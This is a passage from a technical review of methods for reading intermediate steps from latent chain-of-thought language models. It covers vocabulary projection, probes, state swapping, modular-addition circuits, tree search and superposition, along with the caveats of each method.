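| 1 | 30 | 20 (3rd), 300 (10th) |
| 2 | end-of-text marker | whereas (3rd), plus (10th) |
| 3 | answer marker | 5 (2nd), 8 (3rd), 20 (10th) |
| 4 | 40 | 44 (3rd), 4 (10th) |
| 5 | answer marker | 30 (2nd), 332 (10th) |
| 6 | 70 | 74 (3rd), 370 (10th) |

The operands 3 and 10 appear just before their product, 30, and 5 and 8 appear just before 40. The 30 appears again in state 5, and 70 follows in state 6. This closely resembles the gold trace, but the reader has to infer the operations, since the table doesn't show that the model multiplied 10 by 3. The table also contains 20, 44 and 300, which are easy to ignore when one already knows the solution. Seven states with ten words each give up to 70 words in which to find a few small numbers, so a search like this needs a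 measure of how often it succeeds by chance.

### Tuned lenses and linear probes

Vocabulary projection assumes that every layer uses the same code as the last one. A tuned lens relaxes this assumption by first passing the state through a trained linear map and adding a trained vector, with a separate pair for each layer:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\left(W \, \text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\right)$$

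The model's weights stay fixed. Training adjusts A and b until the lens, applied to layer ℓ, predicts the same words as the model's last layer at that position.

With this target, the lens has nothing to correct at the last layer, where most readings of continuous thoughts are taken. Since answer-only training scores no word at a latent position, the lens may also learn to reproduce an arbitrary marker there. It can also learn to predict what later layers will compute, and then show a value that the earlier layer doesn't yet contain. The inspector should test the lens on problems not used to fit it, and compare a lens fitted on ordinary text with one fitted on latent states. A value that appears with only one lens needs further evidence.

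A linear probe has a more direct target, because the inspector chooses the quantity it must predict. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used probes on small CODI models that had learned chains of arithmetic. Each problem gives numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The model starts from s₁ = x₁ and repeatedly computes

$$s_t = s_{t-1} x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 7, 9 and 3, s₂ is 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, which leaves 14, and the answer is 14 × 3 + 1 = 43. Liang and Pan call this a two-hop problem. A probe for s₂ should return 14.

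Their probe multiplies a state of 256 numbers by a matrix with 50 rows, one for each possible value, and picks the value with the highest score. They collected states from about 5,000 problems, kept only the problems that the model had answered correctly, and used 64% of these to fit the probe, 16% to choose the best version and 20% to test it. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. Because of this selection, the results don't show what the states contain when the model fails.

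A random split may not be strict enough. s₂ depends only on x₁ and x₂, which have 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible pairs. If the model answered all 5,000 problems correctly, the probe would train on 3,200 of them, and about three quarters of the test problems would repeat a pair from training. Holding out whole pairs would prevent the probe from scoring well by recognising pairs it saw in training.

The inspector can also run a check with shuffled labels, giving each pair a fixed random value from 0 to 49 and training a second probe to predict it. This value is unrelated to the calculation, so a probe can learn it only by memorising pairs. If the second probe does nearly as well as the first, the first probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model represents s₂.

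### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe automated the reading of the puzzle with a search. It starts from the last step of a gold trace and checks that the answer is among the top ten words at the answer position. It then works backwards, looking for each operand at an earlier position than the result it helps produce. A trace counts as found only if the search locates every step. In one version, operands taken from the question did not need to appear in any latent state.

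On correctly answered problems, the results were:

| Model | Question numbers not allowed as operands | Question numbers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 65% | 93% |
| The other three models | 8% to 17% | 65% to 71% |

The columns differ because the other three models mostly store results, not operands. Allowing numbers from the question is reasonable, since the model can attend to them there, but it makes the test much easier. In a two-step problem such as 5 × 8 = 40, 100 − 40 = 60, the search then only has to find the 40, because a correct answer supplies the 60.

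To check for accidental matches, Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the same search with five traces taken from other problems with the same number of steps. The search found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of cases, even with numbers from the question allowed, so accidental matches explain little of the result. A harder control would use wrong traces built from the same question, such as 10 × 8 = 80, because a model might favour numbers just because they are plausible for that question.

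Longer traces were harder to find. The success rate fell from 99% at two steps to 38% at five for Coconut on GPT-2, and from 85% to 20% for CODI on GPT-2. A five-step trace has four intermediate values instead of one, but if the search missed each value independently at the two-step rate, the five-step rates would still be about 96% and 52%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the decline to the models' limited capacity for long traces. Coconut's training may also contribute, since its six thoughts replaced only the first three written steps and any later steps were deleted.

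The search also found a gold trace for 24% to 36% of wrong answers. One problem asks how much money a girl had at the start if she receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. The model's state contained the intermediate result 40, and the correct answer, 60, was among the top ten words at the answer position, but 140 ranked first. The model had apparently added 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it. Finding a gold trace therefore doesn't show that the model followed it to the end.

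### Finding a trace without a gold one

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, doesn't need a gold trace, which may not exist outside a benchmark. It takes the highest-ranked whole number in each latent state as the result of a step. It then lists the ways to produce that number by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing numbers from the question, earlier results and numbers in a preceding state. To choose between these candidate calculations, it edits the question and checks whether the number in the latent state changes as each calculation implies.

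In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded. State 2 of CODI on Llama reads 17. Both 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10 equal 17, but they make different predictions:

| Edit to the question | Prediction of 22 − 5 | Prediction of 5 + 22 − 10 | Number in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
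| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The readings match 22 − 5 every time. Later states complete the solution with 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390. The first edit alone would also have supported the false candidate, so a rule that requires only one successful edit is too lenient.

For Coconut on GPT-2, the method found and verified a complete trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three edits, 84% when it had to pass two and 67% when it had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower on wrong answers. It was also up to 49 points lower for Coconut on Llama than on GPT-2, but the base model made little difference for CODI.

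Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that a model is more likely to go wrong when it skips steps, and that a missing trace could therefore warn of an error. But some traces may be missing because of the search method. If a model miscalculates 17 + 22 as 38, the search may find no combination of the available numbers that gives 38, even though the model attempted every step.

The edits show that the number in the state changes with the question as the result of a particular step would. They don't show that the model uses that number afterwards, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe make no causal claim for either method.

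### Swapping intermediate values

To test whether the model uses these numbers, Cywinski and colleagues moved them between problems. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, and then every member recruits 2 people. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. In CODI on Llama, vocabulary projection showed the 8 in the third latent state and the 16 in the fifth. Across 1,000 problems of this kind, the two intermediate values had high probabilities at these positions, even when the final answer was wrong.

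They then replaced one latent state at a time with an average of states from other problems. Accuracy didn't change when those problems had the same intermediate values, but when the values differed, it fell notably at the third and fifth states and nowhere else. The unchanged accuracy in the first case shows that the replacement itself did no damage, so the drop must come from the changed values.

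A further test replaced the fifth state with an average that represented a different second value. If 20 replaces the 16, for example, the answer should become 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than without a replacement or with a random vector. This is the best evidence so far that a decoded number in CODI works as an intermediate value. The predicted answer still didn't appear very often, perhaps because the model could still partly work from the original numbers in the question.

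Cywinski and colleagues therefore also hid the numbers in the question, by averaging the model's activations there over 50 versions of the same problem with different numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent states raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with a baseline of 55%. States from other problems worked equally well if they had the same intermediate values, but did not raise accuracy if the values differed. The intermediate values thus account for nearly everything useful that the latent states supplied in this test, but they were often not enough for the model to answer correctly.

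All the problems came from 20 templates with small numbers and exactly two intermediate values. Finding the right state to replace would be much harder if each problem had a different structure.

### What changes in longer chains

Liang and Pan combined reading and patching on chains of different lengths. Their main model had three layers and six thoughts. On two-hop problems, vocabulary projection gave the intermediate value s₂ an average probability of 36% to 71% across the six thoughts. Linear probes recovered s₂ almost perfectly from every thought.

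They next took pairs of problems with the same x₃ but different values of s₂, and copied a state from one problem into the other. This made the model switch to the other problem's answer in 90.1% of cases at the opening marker, 80.1% at the first thought and 71.5% at the second. The rate was 0.5% at the fifth thought and zero at the sixth, even though s₂ was readable in the sixth.

The later copies were still usable, though. When Liang and Pan let the answer position attend to only one of the latent positions, the third thought alone preserved 94% of the correct answers, and even the sixth preserved 28%. The model had the same value in several places and relied mainly on the earlier ones, so a swap at a late position left those unchanged.

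The model processed the last input, x₃, differently. In runs with an altered x₃, restoring the thoughts never brought back the original answer, but restoring the state at the answer position after the second layer always did. The model therefore performed its last step at the answer position, so reading only the thoughts would miss it.

On three-hop problems, both intermediate values became readable in most training runs, one in an earlier latent state and the other in a later one. With four or more hops, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. This held for chains of up to 31 hops, and varying the number of thoughts between 1 and 20 didn't reliably make the earlier values readable.

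Liang and Pan attribute this to how much information each step discards. Multiplying by 25 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 gives 0 for every even number and 25 for every odd one, so only whether the earlier value was even or odd affects later steps. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 cause some information loss of this kind. A model can often predict the answer from the last few steps, so keeping the early values helps it little. If the divisor is a prime number, no step loses information. With the primes 41, 43 and 47, CODI's accuracy on chains of up to 31 hops fell below 9%, and its intermediate values were no longer readable. Given such low accuracy, the most likely reason is that the model never learned the calculation.

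When Liang and Pan removed the written traces and the distillation loss from CODI's training, leaving only the loss on the answer, they could no longer reliably read the late intermediate values. But on five-hop problems, an ordinary three-layer transformer trained without thoughts and only on final answers did show each intermediate value at the position of the next input. A five-layer version showed almost none of them.

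Readable steps can therefore arise without gold traces, but a modest change to the network can remove them. The task may also have made readable steps more likely. CODI's training in these experiments included shorter chains, and the final answer to a two-number chain is the first intermediate value of a longer one. If the ordinary transformer trained on the same mixture, it had already been trained to output many of the values that the projection later found.

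### Steps that store and steps that compute

*Scratchpad Thinking* (2025), a workshop paper on CODI, describes a cycle in which even-numbered latent steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps compute with them. Interfering with numerical features did the most damage at the storage steps. When the model was forced to answer early, its accuracy jumped after the computing steps.

This fits the results of Cywinski and colleagues, who used a different base model. Their third and fifth states are states 2 and 4 counting from 0, which would both be storage steps. In the medals problem, CODI on Llama likewise held 17 in state 2 and 39 in state 4.

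It is less clear how general the cycle is. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw a similar alternation in CODI on GPT-2, no clear alternation in CODI on Llama, and none in Coconut. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found alternation of varying strength and timing in Coconut and in a GPT-2 model trained only to write its reasoning as text. If a model with no latent training shows the same pattern, CODI's training can't be the only cause. The two studies may disagree about Coconut because Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues measured how often decoded words matched gold intermediate values at each step, whereas Dilgren and Wiegreffe judged by inspecting projections. An inspector should check for storage steps in each new model before assuming that even-numbered steps hold the results.

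### Similarity is not use

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, make a stronger claim, that latent vectors are compressed and faithful encodings of reasoning steps. They compared latent states with the states that arise when a model writes the same steps as text, and they report three kinds of correspondence:

- Problems that had similar latent states also tended to have similar states in written reasoning. They measured this with centred kernel alignment, which compares the pattern of similarities among problems in two sets of states.
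- A linear map could predict the written-reasoning state from the latent one, improving the cosine similarity by 0.61 over using the latent state unchanged.
- Vocabulary projection had a top-1 accuracy of 0.38 for tokens in the matching written step.

All of these results could occur even if the model did not use the latent states. Two sets of states can have the same pattern of similarities because both reflect the question, such as whether it is about prices or distances. A linear map can also score well by predicting features that all written steps share. A better baseline would be to fit the map on latent states shuffled between problems and measure how much of the 0.61 remains.

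Their interventions also support the claim only weakly. Removing all the latent states changed 10.7% of the answers. Transplanting the whole latent sequence from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas transplanting written reasoning changed 95.0%. Small edits to an early state changed up to 24.1%, but one kind of edit followed the gradient that raises the probability of the correct answer. The success of that edit shows that the answer is sensitive to the state, but doesn't show that the state encodes a reasoning step.

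Aswal and colleagues tested more generally whether readable states indicate latent reasoning. They trained a version of GPT-2 on Coconut's schedule but replaced the continuous thoughts with learned tokens that don't feed any state back into the model. Vocabulary projection revealed intermediate values at these tokens more often than in CODI, even though the model solved only 26.4% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 41.8% for CODI. In every model they tested, the positions of thoughts matched the positions of their corresponding steps much less closely for later steps.

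This means decoded numbers don't prove a mechanism that depends on feeding thoughts back, but they may still be meaningful. The original GPT-2, which was not trained on these problems, showed almost none, so the projection itself did not produce them. A model can also calculate useful values at learned tokens. A swap like the one Cywinski and colleagues carried out can test whether the model uses them.

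### Common failures

Vocabulary projection shows one token at a time, so it can miss a number that spans several tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe let the first non-zero whole-number token stand for the whole number, which turns 0.5 into 5. In one problem, the gold trace contained 21 but the projection showed 210 and 2100, and it is unclear whether these were versions of the 21. Percentages are also hard to match, because a model may represent 30% as 30 while the gold trace writes it as 30/100. Forward chaining avoids these cases by requiring single-token numbers that don't repeat within a problem, but only 460 of the 1,319 test problems met this condition. Its success rates therefore come from an unusually easy part of the test set.

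Operators rarely appear. The puzzle's "plus" ranked tenth, in a state with no clear role. Forward chaining avoids this problem by trying all four arithmetic operations, which is practical for school arithmetic but not for problems with unknown or numerous possible operations. It also can't tell 2 + 2 from 2 × 2 until an edit distinguishes them. Problems with only a few possible results, such as true and false, are even harder because the same reading fits many different steps.

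A method that works on one model may fail on another. An inspector usually has to refit a tuned lens or probe for each model, since separately trained models can use different codes. Settings for vocabulary projection can also fail to transfer. For example, forward chaining looks for operands one position before the result in Coconut and two positions before it in CODI. With the wrong setting, an inspector could conclude that a model has no readable steps when they are one position away. The inspector should first try the method on problems where a swap has already shown which state holds the value.

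## When latent states do not match the expected steps

Suppose an inspector has tried every sensible layer and position, and the 48 of 12 × 34 still does not appear. There are at least four possible explanations:

- **Unfamiliar code.** The model computes 48 but stores it in a form that the reading method can't decode.
- **Different steps.** The model uses other intermediate values, or produces the expected ones in another order.
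- **Several candidates.** One latent state holds several possible next steps, so none of them stands out.
- **Shortcut.** The model gets the answer without the intended steps.

Unfamiliar codes and reordered steps are easiest to study in small networks that researchers trained without targets for the hidden steps and then reverse-engineered.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. The loss depended only on the answer, and the training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted these pairs perfectly but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

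A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is too large. The network instead places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by rotation. With 12 in place of 113, it would calculate 9 + 5 like this:

1. The 9 sits at 270° and the 5 at 150°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5.
2. It combines them using two trigonometric identities:

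$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b = 0 \times (-0.87) - (-1) \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

$$\sin(a+b) = \sin a\cos b + \cos a\sin b = (-1) \times (-0.87) + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.87$$

3. This is the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The output layer scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from this point, so 2 scores 1, 3 scores 0.87 and 8 scores −1.

This calculation doesn't use the ordinary total, 14, because 14 and 2 are the same point on the circle. An inspector who looked for 14 as the intermediate value would be looking for an unnecessary step.

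With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbour 0.998, a difference that is hard to detect. The network therefore repeats the calculation at five frequencies, for which counting to 113 means going around the circle 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times. If all five scores counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and its neighbour about −2.

A probe that predicts a number as one weighted sum would do badly on this code, because the sine and cosine rise and fall many times between 0 and 112. But a probe could succeed by scoring each of the 113 values separately, because the score for a value c, cos(w(a − c)), is a weighted sum of the stored sine and cosine.

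Nanda and colleagues found the code with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. Only six frequencies were prominent in the vectors for the input numbers, and later parts of the network made significant use of just five. The researchers then tested this account by changing the network's activations:

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.
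- The account says that the output layer reads ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions in the feed-forward layer halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess.

This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the account predicted which parts the network could lose without performing worse. But the analysis took a lot of manual work, and it started with a clue that most tasks lack: remainders repeat in a cycle, so waves are natural to look for.

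Later work found more variety. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach to other group operations, a family of mathematical tasks that includes this kind of addition. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that transformers learn modular addition by one of two algorithms, the "Clock" method above or a less familiar one they called "Pizza". *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) adds that they also found one network could contain several algorithms in parallel. *Clustering and Alignment* also describes work by Quirke and Barez on ordinary multi-digit addition, in which transformers processed the digits in parallel streams and used different algorithms for different positions. Someone who expected the digits to appear one after another, as in written addition, would misread such a network.

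### Searching a tree from the far end

Hidden steps can also run in the opposite direction from the written answer. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) gave a six-layer transformer the edges of a 16-node tree, a goal and the root. The model had to write the path from the root to the goal, and it did so without error for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The loss scored each node of the path but none of the hidden steps needed to choose that node.

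Suppose the path is 1, 2, 4, 7, where 1 is the root and 7 the goal. To write the 2, the model first has to find out which branch leads to 7. It does this by climbing from the goal:

| Layer | Node that attention brings to the last position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7, the goal |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, the root |

The climb depends on the first layer, which copies each parent node to the position of its child. Each later layer can then find the current node in the edge list and fetch its parent. An inspector who expected the 2 before the 4 would find the 4 first.

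Linear probes supported the preparation step. At the child's position, a probe for the full edge had an F1 score of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it, where 1 is perfect. For the climb, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from another input that should mean the same thing. If layer 3 really supplies the node two edges above the goal, its attention output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there, however much they differ elsewhere. They measured how much performance survived:

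$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

Here L_random is the loss of a uniform guess. The result is 1 if the swap does not increase the loss and 0 if it leaves the model no better than guessing. It was close to 1 for paths of up to five edges, the most the model can climb in the five layers after the first.

On longer paths, the model used two other mechanisms. It started extra climbs from other nodes and stored the results at positions that no longer held useful information, such as commas, so an inspector who read only the last position would have missed some of the search. Replacing these states had no effect on paths of up to four edges but a significant effect on paths longer than five. The last two layers also favoured children of the current node that had children of their own, which is often a good guess on a long path. The model therefore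 searched properly on short paths but relied partly on a shortcut on long ones.

The training data may have made the search easier to learn. The last nodes of every path are only a few steps up the tree from the goal, so the model always had some easier predictions to learn from, as models trained on mixed depths do. The detailed analysis covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although training used random order.

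*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) gives a theoretical account of a related task. It constructs a one-layer transformer that traces the path from goal to root, and a two-stage version that then gives the path from root to goal. Both output the steps one after another, so the steps can be read without decoding latent states.

### Two-hop facts learned late

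A network can also represent the expected step before learning to use it. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on made-up facts with the same structure as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The model also saw many two-hop combinations, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964", and the loss scored only the last item. The intermediate value, here Michelle, is called the bridge.

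After about 14,000 updates, the model had learned over 99% of its training data, but its accuracy on new combinations had never exceeded 9.2%. With roughly 50 times as much training, that accuracy became almost perfect. By then, layers up to the fifth looked up the bridge entity and stored it at the position of "wife", and the layers above used it to find the year.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on the stored bridge. They changed the first relation so that the answer changed, copied the layer-5 state from that run into the original run, and counted how often the prediction changed. The prediction rarely changed at the start of grokking and changed much more often later, although vocabulary projection had shown the bridge at that position from the start. At first, the model was probably recalling memorised answers, even though an inspector using only the projection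 would have found the expected step.

Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much each method has to store. Their analysis used about 38,000 single facts and nine times as many combinations. Memorising all of these takes about 380,000 entries. The two-hop method takes at most about 76,000, because the lower and upper layers may each need their own copy of every single fact. Over long training, weight decay favours the method that stores less.

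The two copies also explain why the model could not use a fact in a combination if that fact had appeared in training only by itself, even after two million updates. Nothing in training pushed the upper layers to store that fact. An inspector can use such facts to test whether a model has learned a general two-hop method or one that works only for facts it has already seen in combinations.

The bridge was probably readable because the single facts had trained the model to output "Michelle" as an answer.

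### Many paths in one continuous thought

If a latent state holds several candidates, a search for one expected value may fail even though the state encodes values in a familiar way. Hao and colleagues argue that Coconut's latent states hold several candidates. They let the model produce one or two continuous thoughts on a ProsQA problem, then made it write the next step in words. In the problem, Alex leads to four categories, including lempus and grimpus. After one thought, the most probable category was lempus (0.33). After two, it was rorpus (0.87), which follows from grimpus, not lempus.

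They interpret this as a breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time. Across the test set, the probabilities were more spread out after the first thought than after the second, which is consistent with the search narrowing.

Both a search and a model that was unsure at first would produce these numbers. Language models often spread probability over several words without working out where each one leads. Hao and colleagues' comparisons also give little evidence that a model needs continuous thoughts to solve ProsQA. Coconut scored 97.0%, while models trained on the same schedule scored 96.6% with fixed pause tokens and 95.5% with nothing in place of the deleted steps.

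There is a better argument that continuous thoughts could support such a search. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, constructed weights for a two-layer transformer that carries it out. Each node v has its own vector u_v, and the thought after c steps combines all the nodes that are reachable within c steps, a set called V_c:

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

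Take a graph with edges R→A, R→B, A→C and B→D, and suppose the question is whether R leads to D or to an unconnected node E. If the node vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, the thoughts are

$$t_1 = \frac{u_R + u_A + u_B}{\sqrt{3}}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{u_R + u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D}{\sqrt{5}}$$

To get from t₁ to t₂, attention finds every edge that starts at a node in the current thought and adds the node at its end. This makes the weights uneven and adds a little noise, so the feed-forward network removes very small components and evens out the rest. The match between t₂ and D is 1/√5, or 0.45, and the match with E is 0. A written chain of thought would have to follow either A or B first, and might end up at C.

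A vocabulary projection of t₂ would show five equally strong nodes and no single next step, which would be correct because the state holds all five.

*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) uses a simplified two-layer transformer to study how training might produce weights for this kind of search. It focuses on how strongly the model favors nodes that follow from its current ones. Under the paper's assumptions, the strength of this preference stays bounded during training, so the model keeps some weight on several paths instead of putting it all on one.

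### Do trained models search this way?

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for superposition, meaning several candidates in one state, in three kinds of model.

Some models used Soft Thinking without any training for latent reasoning. This method averages the vectors of possible next words, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the result back in as the next input. In the 32-billion-parameter QwQ model, replacing this average with the single most probable word barely changed the later states (cosine similarity 0.996). But the mixtures contained little superposition to begin with, since their average entropy was 0.18 nats, about the same as a 95–5 split between two words.

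A further test gave several random words equal weight. In the pretrained model Pythia-1B, the predictions still became concentrated on a few words in the last layers, while in an untrained network they stayed spread out. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that next-word training teaches models to commit to a few words. This would plausibly explain why a pretrained model drops candidates, although a model with a narrow prediction at the last layer could still represent other candidates in directions that the output layer ignores.

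The next models were pretrained, then fine-tuned with Coconut on ProsQA. Removing the thoughts reduced accuracy by at most 1.0 point in four models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Vocabulary projection also showed no progress from step to step, as the final answer dominated from the start. In a model that wrote out its reasoning, each correct next step dominated until the last one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe similarly found, using early stopping, that Coconut usually had its ProsQA answer before any thoughts.

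Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call this a shortcut, in which the model finds the answer in one forward pass and copies it through the thoughts. The projections alone don't establish this because, as the researchers acknowledge, their tests would miss steps carried out inside that pass. Jin and colleagues provide better evidence by editing the problems. Their Coconut model mostly kept its old answer when an edited statement should have changed it.

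Only small models trained from scratch showed signs of superposition. In a two-layer model, most of the probability at each thought went to the correct next node, but a substantial share went to its neighbours. Removing the thoughts reduced accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

This fits the theory, with two reservations. First, the model was trained to name the i-th node on the path after i thoughts, so the training was not answer-only. This could also explain why accuracy fell so far, since with no thoughts the model may have named a node near the start of the path instead of guessing at the answer. Second, the probability on neighbouring nodes could also be uncertainty about which of them to name.

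Wider models benefited most from their thoughts. Of two models with about 15 million parameters, the one with two layers and 768 numbers per state scored 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without them, while the one with 12 layers and 320 numbers per state scored 72.4% and 70.0%. One might expect this if each candidate needs its own direction, since a state of 320 numbers has room for at most 320 perpendicular directions. A larger model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per state scored 91.2% with thoughts and 34.1% without them, so depth alone doesn't remove the dependence on thoughts.

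### Does stronger supervision change this?

Cui and colleagues compared Coconut and CODI, which they class as weakly supervised, with SIM-CoT and CoLaR, which give each latent state a target. They tested SIM-CoT as an addition to CODI. CoLaR trains latent states to match averages over several tokens of the written reasoning.

To look for shortcuts, they added random noise to the latent embedding before the model answered. The noise was about 100 times the size of the embedding. The table shows accuracy before and after:

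| Method | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama | ProsQA, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut (weak) | 37.0 / 20.6 | 34.1 / 3.8 | 99.4 / 99.4 | 97.8 / 89.0 |
| CODI (weak) | 55.6 / 27.5 | 43.6 / 8.9 | 100.0 / 99.6 | 80.8 / 80.8 |
| SIM-CoT (strong) | 56.0 / 10.1 | 42.2 / 7.1 | 100.0 / 97.6 | 80.6 / 75.6 |
| CoLaR (strong) | 25.2 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 2.8 | 98.2 / 60.9 | 77.5 / 46.8 |
| Written steps | 61.7 / 0.0 | 43.6 / 0.1 | 90.6 / 0.4 | 81.0 / 0.0 |

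Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts. The Llama results on GSM8K support this, since Coconut and CODI kept about half of their accuracy, while the strongly supervised methods kept less than a fifth. On GPT-2 the pattern disappears, and Coconut kept the smallest share, at 11%. On ProsQA, only CoLaR depended heavily on its latent states. SIM-CoT hardly depended on them, despite its stronger supervision.

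To test the search claim, they used a GPT-2 Coconut model on GSM8K, where shortcuts seemed weakest. The original model tended to jump straight to the answer when given fewer latent thoughts than usual. They fixed this by mixing examples from earlier training stages into later ones, which also raised accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1%. They then replaced the first few written steps with latent ones, sampled the rest of the solution 100 times, and counted the different results. For comparison, they had the model write those first steps as text.

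| Steps before sampling | Different next steps, latent | Different next steps, written | Different final answers, latent | Different final answers, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 28.4 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 3.3 | 25.5 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 21.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 17.2 | 2.0 | 17.7 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.3 | 15.8 | 1.4 |

Latent steps left far more possibilities open. But the number of candidates fell after the second step, whereas a breadth-first search should collect more as it goes deeper. Cui and colleagues suggest that the model prunes some paths.

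Even the larger number of distinct results is weak evidence for parallel paths, because uncertainty in the model's arithmetic would also produce many different numbers. After one latent step, at least one of the 100 samples was correct for 82.3% of problems, compared with 62.2% after one written step, but more distinct answers give more chances to be right. The most common answer was correct about equally often, at 44.2% for the latent step and 44.1% for the written step. After five steps, it was correct less often in the latent version, at 39.4% compared with 43.6%.

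Cui and colleagues also propose a trade-off, in which stronger supervision reduces shortcuts but leaves fewer candidates. Two of the GPT-2 results fit this: the improved Coconut model gave an average of 15.8 different answers after all its latent steps, and CoLaR gave 3.2. The other methods fit less well. CODI, which is weakly supervised, gave slightly fewer answers than SIM-CoT on GPT-2 (13.0 and 13.6) and the fewest of any method on Llama. The trade-off is a reasonable hypothesis, but these results don't establish it, because the evidence comes largely from CoLaR with GPT-2, which solved only 18.4% of the problems.

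### Latent steps as a path through space

Another approach ignores what the states encode and measures how they move. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, treated the six latent states of GPT-2 models as points along a path. They measured the distance between successive points, the change in direction, and a quantity based on the ratio of successive distances:

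$$\lambda(t) = \log \frac{\lVert z_{t+1} - z_t \rVert}{\lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert}$$

If one move has length 10 and the next has length 20, λ is 0.69. If the next has length 5, λ is −0.69. On GSM8K, CODI's λ was negative throughout, and the paper calls CODI a stable attractor, meaning a system that settles into a limited region. Coconut's λ had a sharp positive spike at the third step, which the paper interprets as the model exploring several reasoning paths. The spike disappeared in a version trained with SIM-CoT.

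The spike may have a simpler explanation, because Coconut's states moved unusually little between the second and third steps. If three successive moves had lengths of 20, 5 and 20, λ would jump to 1.39 merely because the last move returned to normal length.

Duraipandian and colleagues call λ a surrogate for Lyapunov sensitivity, which measures whether two paths that start close together move apart. Following one path can't show this, because successive moves could grow longer even while paths from similar problems converged. Distances also depend on the code, so λ could change without any change in the answers. They say that linking these patterns to reasoning would require causal tests.

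A more direct test of sensitivity added noise to the input and measured how far the latent states moved. Relative to their size, Coconut's states moved more than CODI's, which the paper attributes partly to Coconut's states being smaller. The paths of the latent states do not clearly distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The paper's discussion links correct answers in CODI to shorter paths, but its appendix reports slightly longer paths for correct answers in both methods. In a projection onto the two main directions of variation, the average paths for right and wrong answers almost coincided. An inspector could use these measurements to find a step that behaves unusually, but they can't show whether that step holds one candidate or several.

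### Telling the explanations apart

Swapping states between problems is particularly useful here because the inspector doesn't have to decode them. In the earlier networks for (a + b)c, A and B store the sum a + b in different codes, while C stores ac and bc. The inspector runs (1 + 6) × 2 and copies the state from that run into a run on (3 + 4) × 5. The sum a + b is 7 in both problems, but c differs.

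Networks A and B should still answer 35, because the copied state represents 7 in both and they take c = 5 from their own problem. Network C should answer 14, because its copied state holds 2 and 12. An answer of 35 from network B would show that it stores the 7 in an unfamiliar code, while an answer of 14 from network C would show that it uses a different method. The inspector should also repeat the swap at several layers and positions, because the places where it works show the order of the steps.

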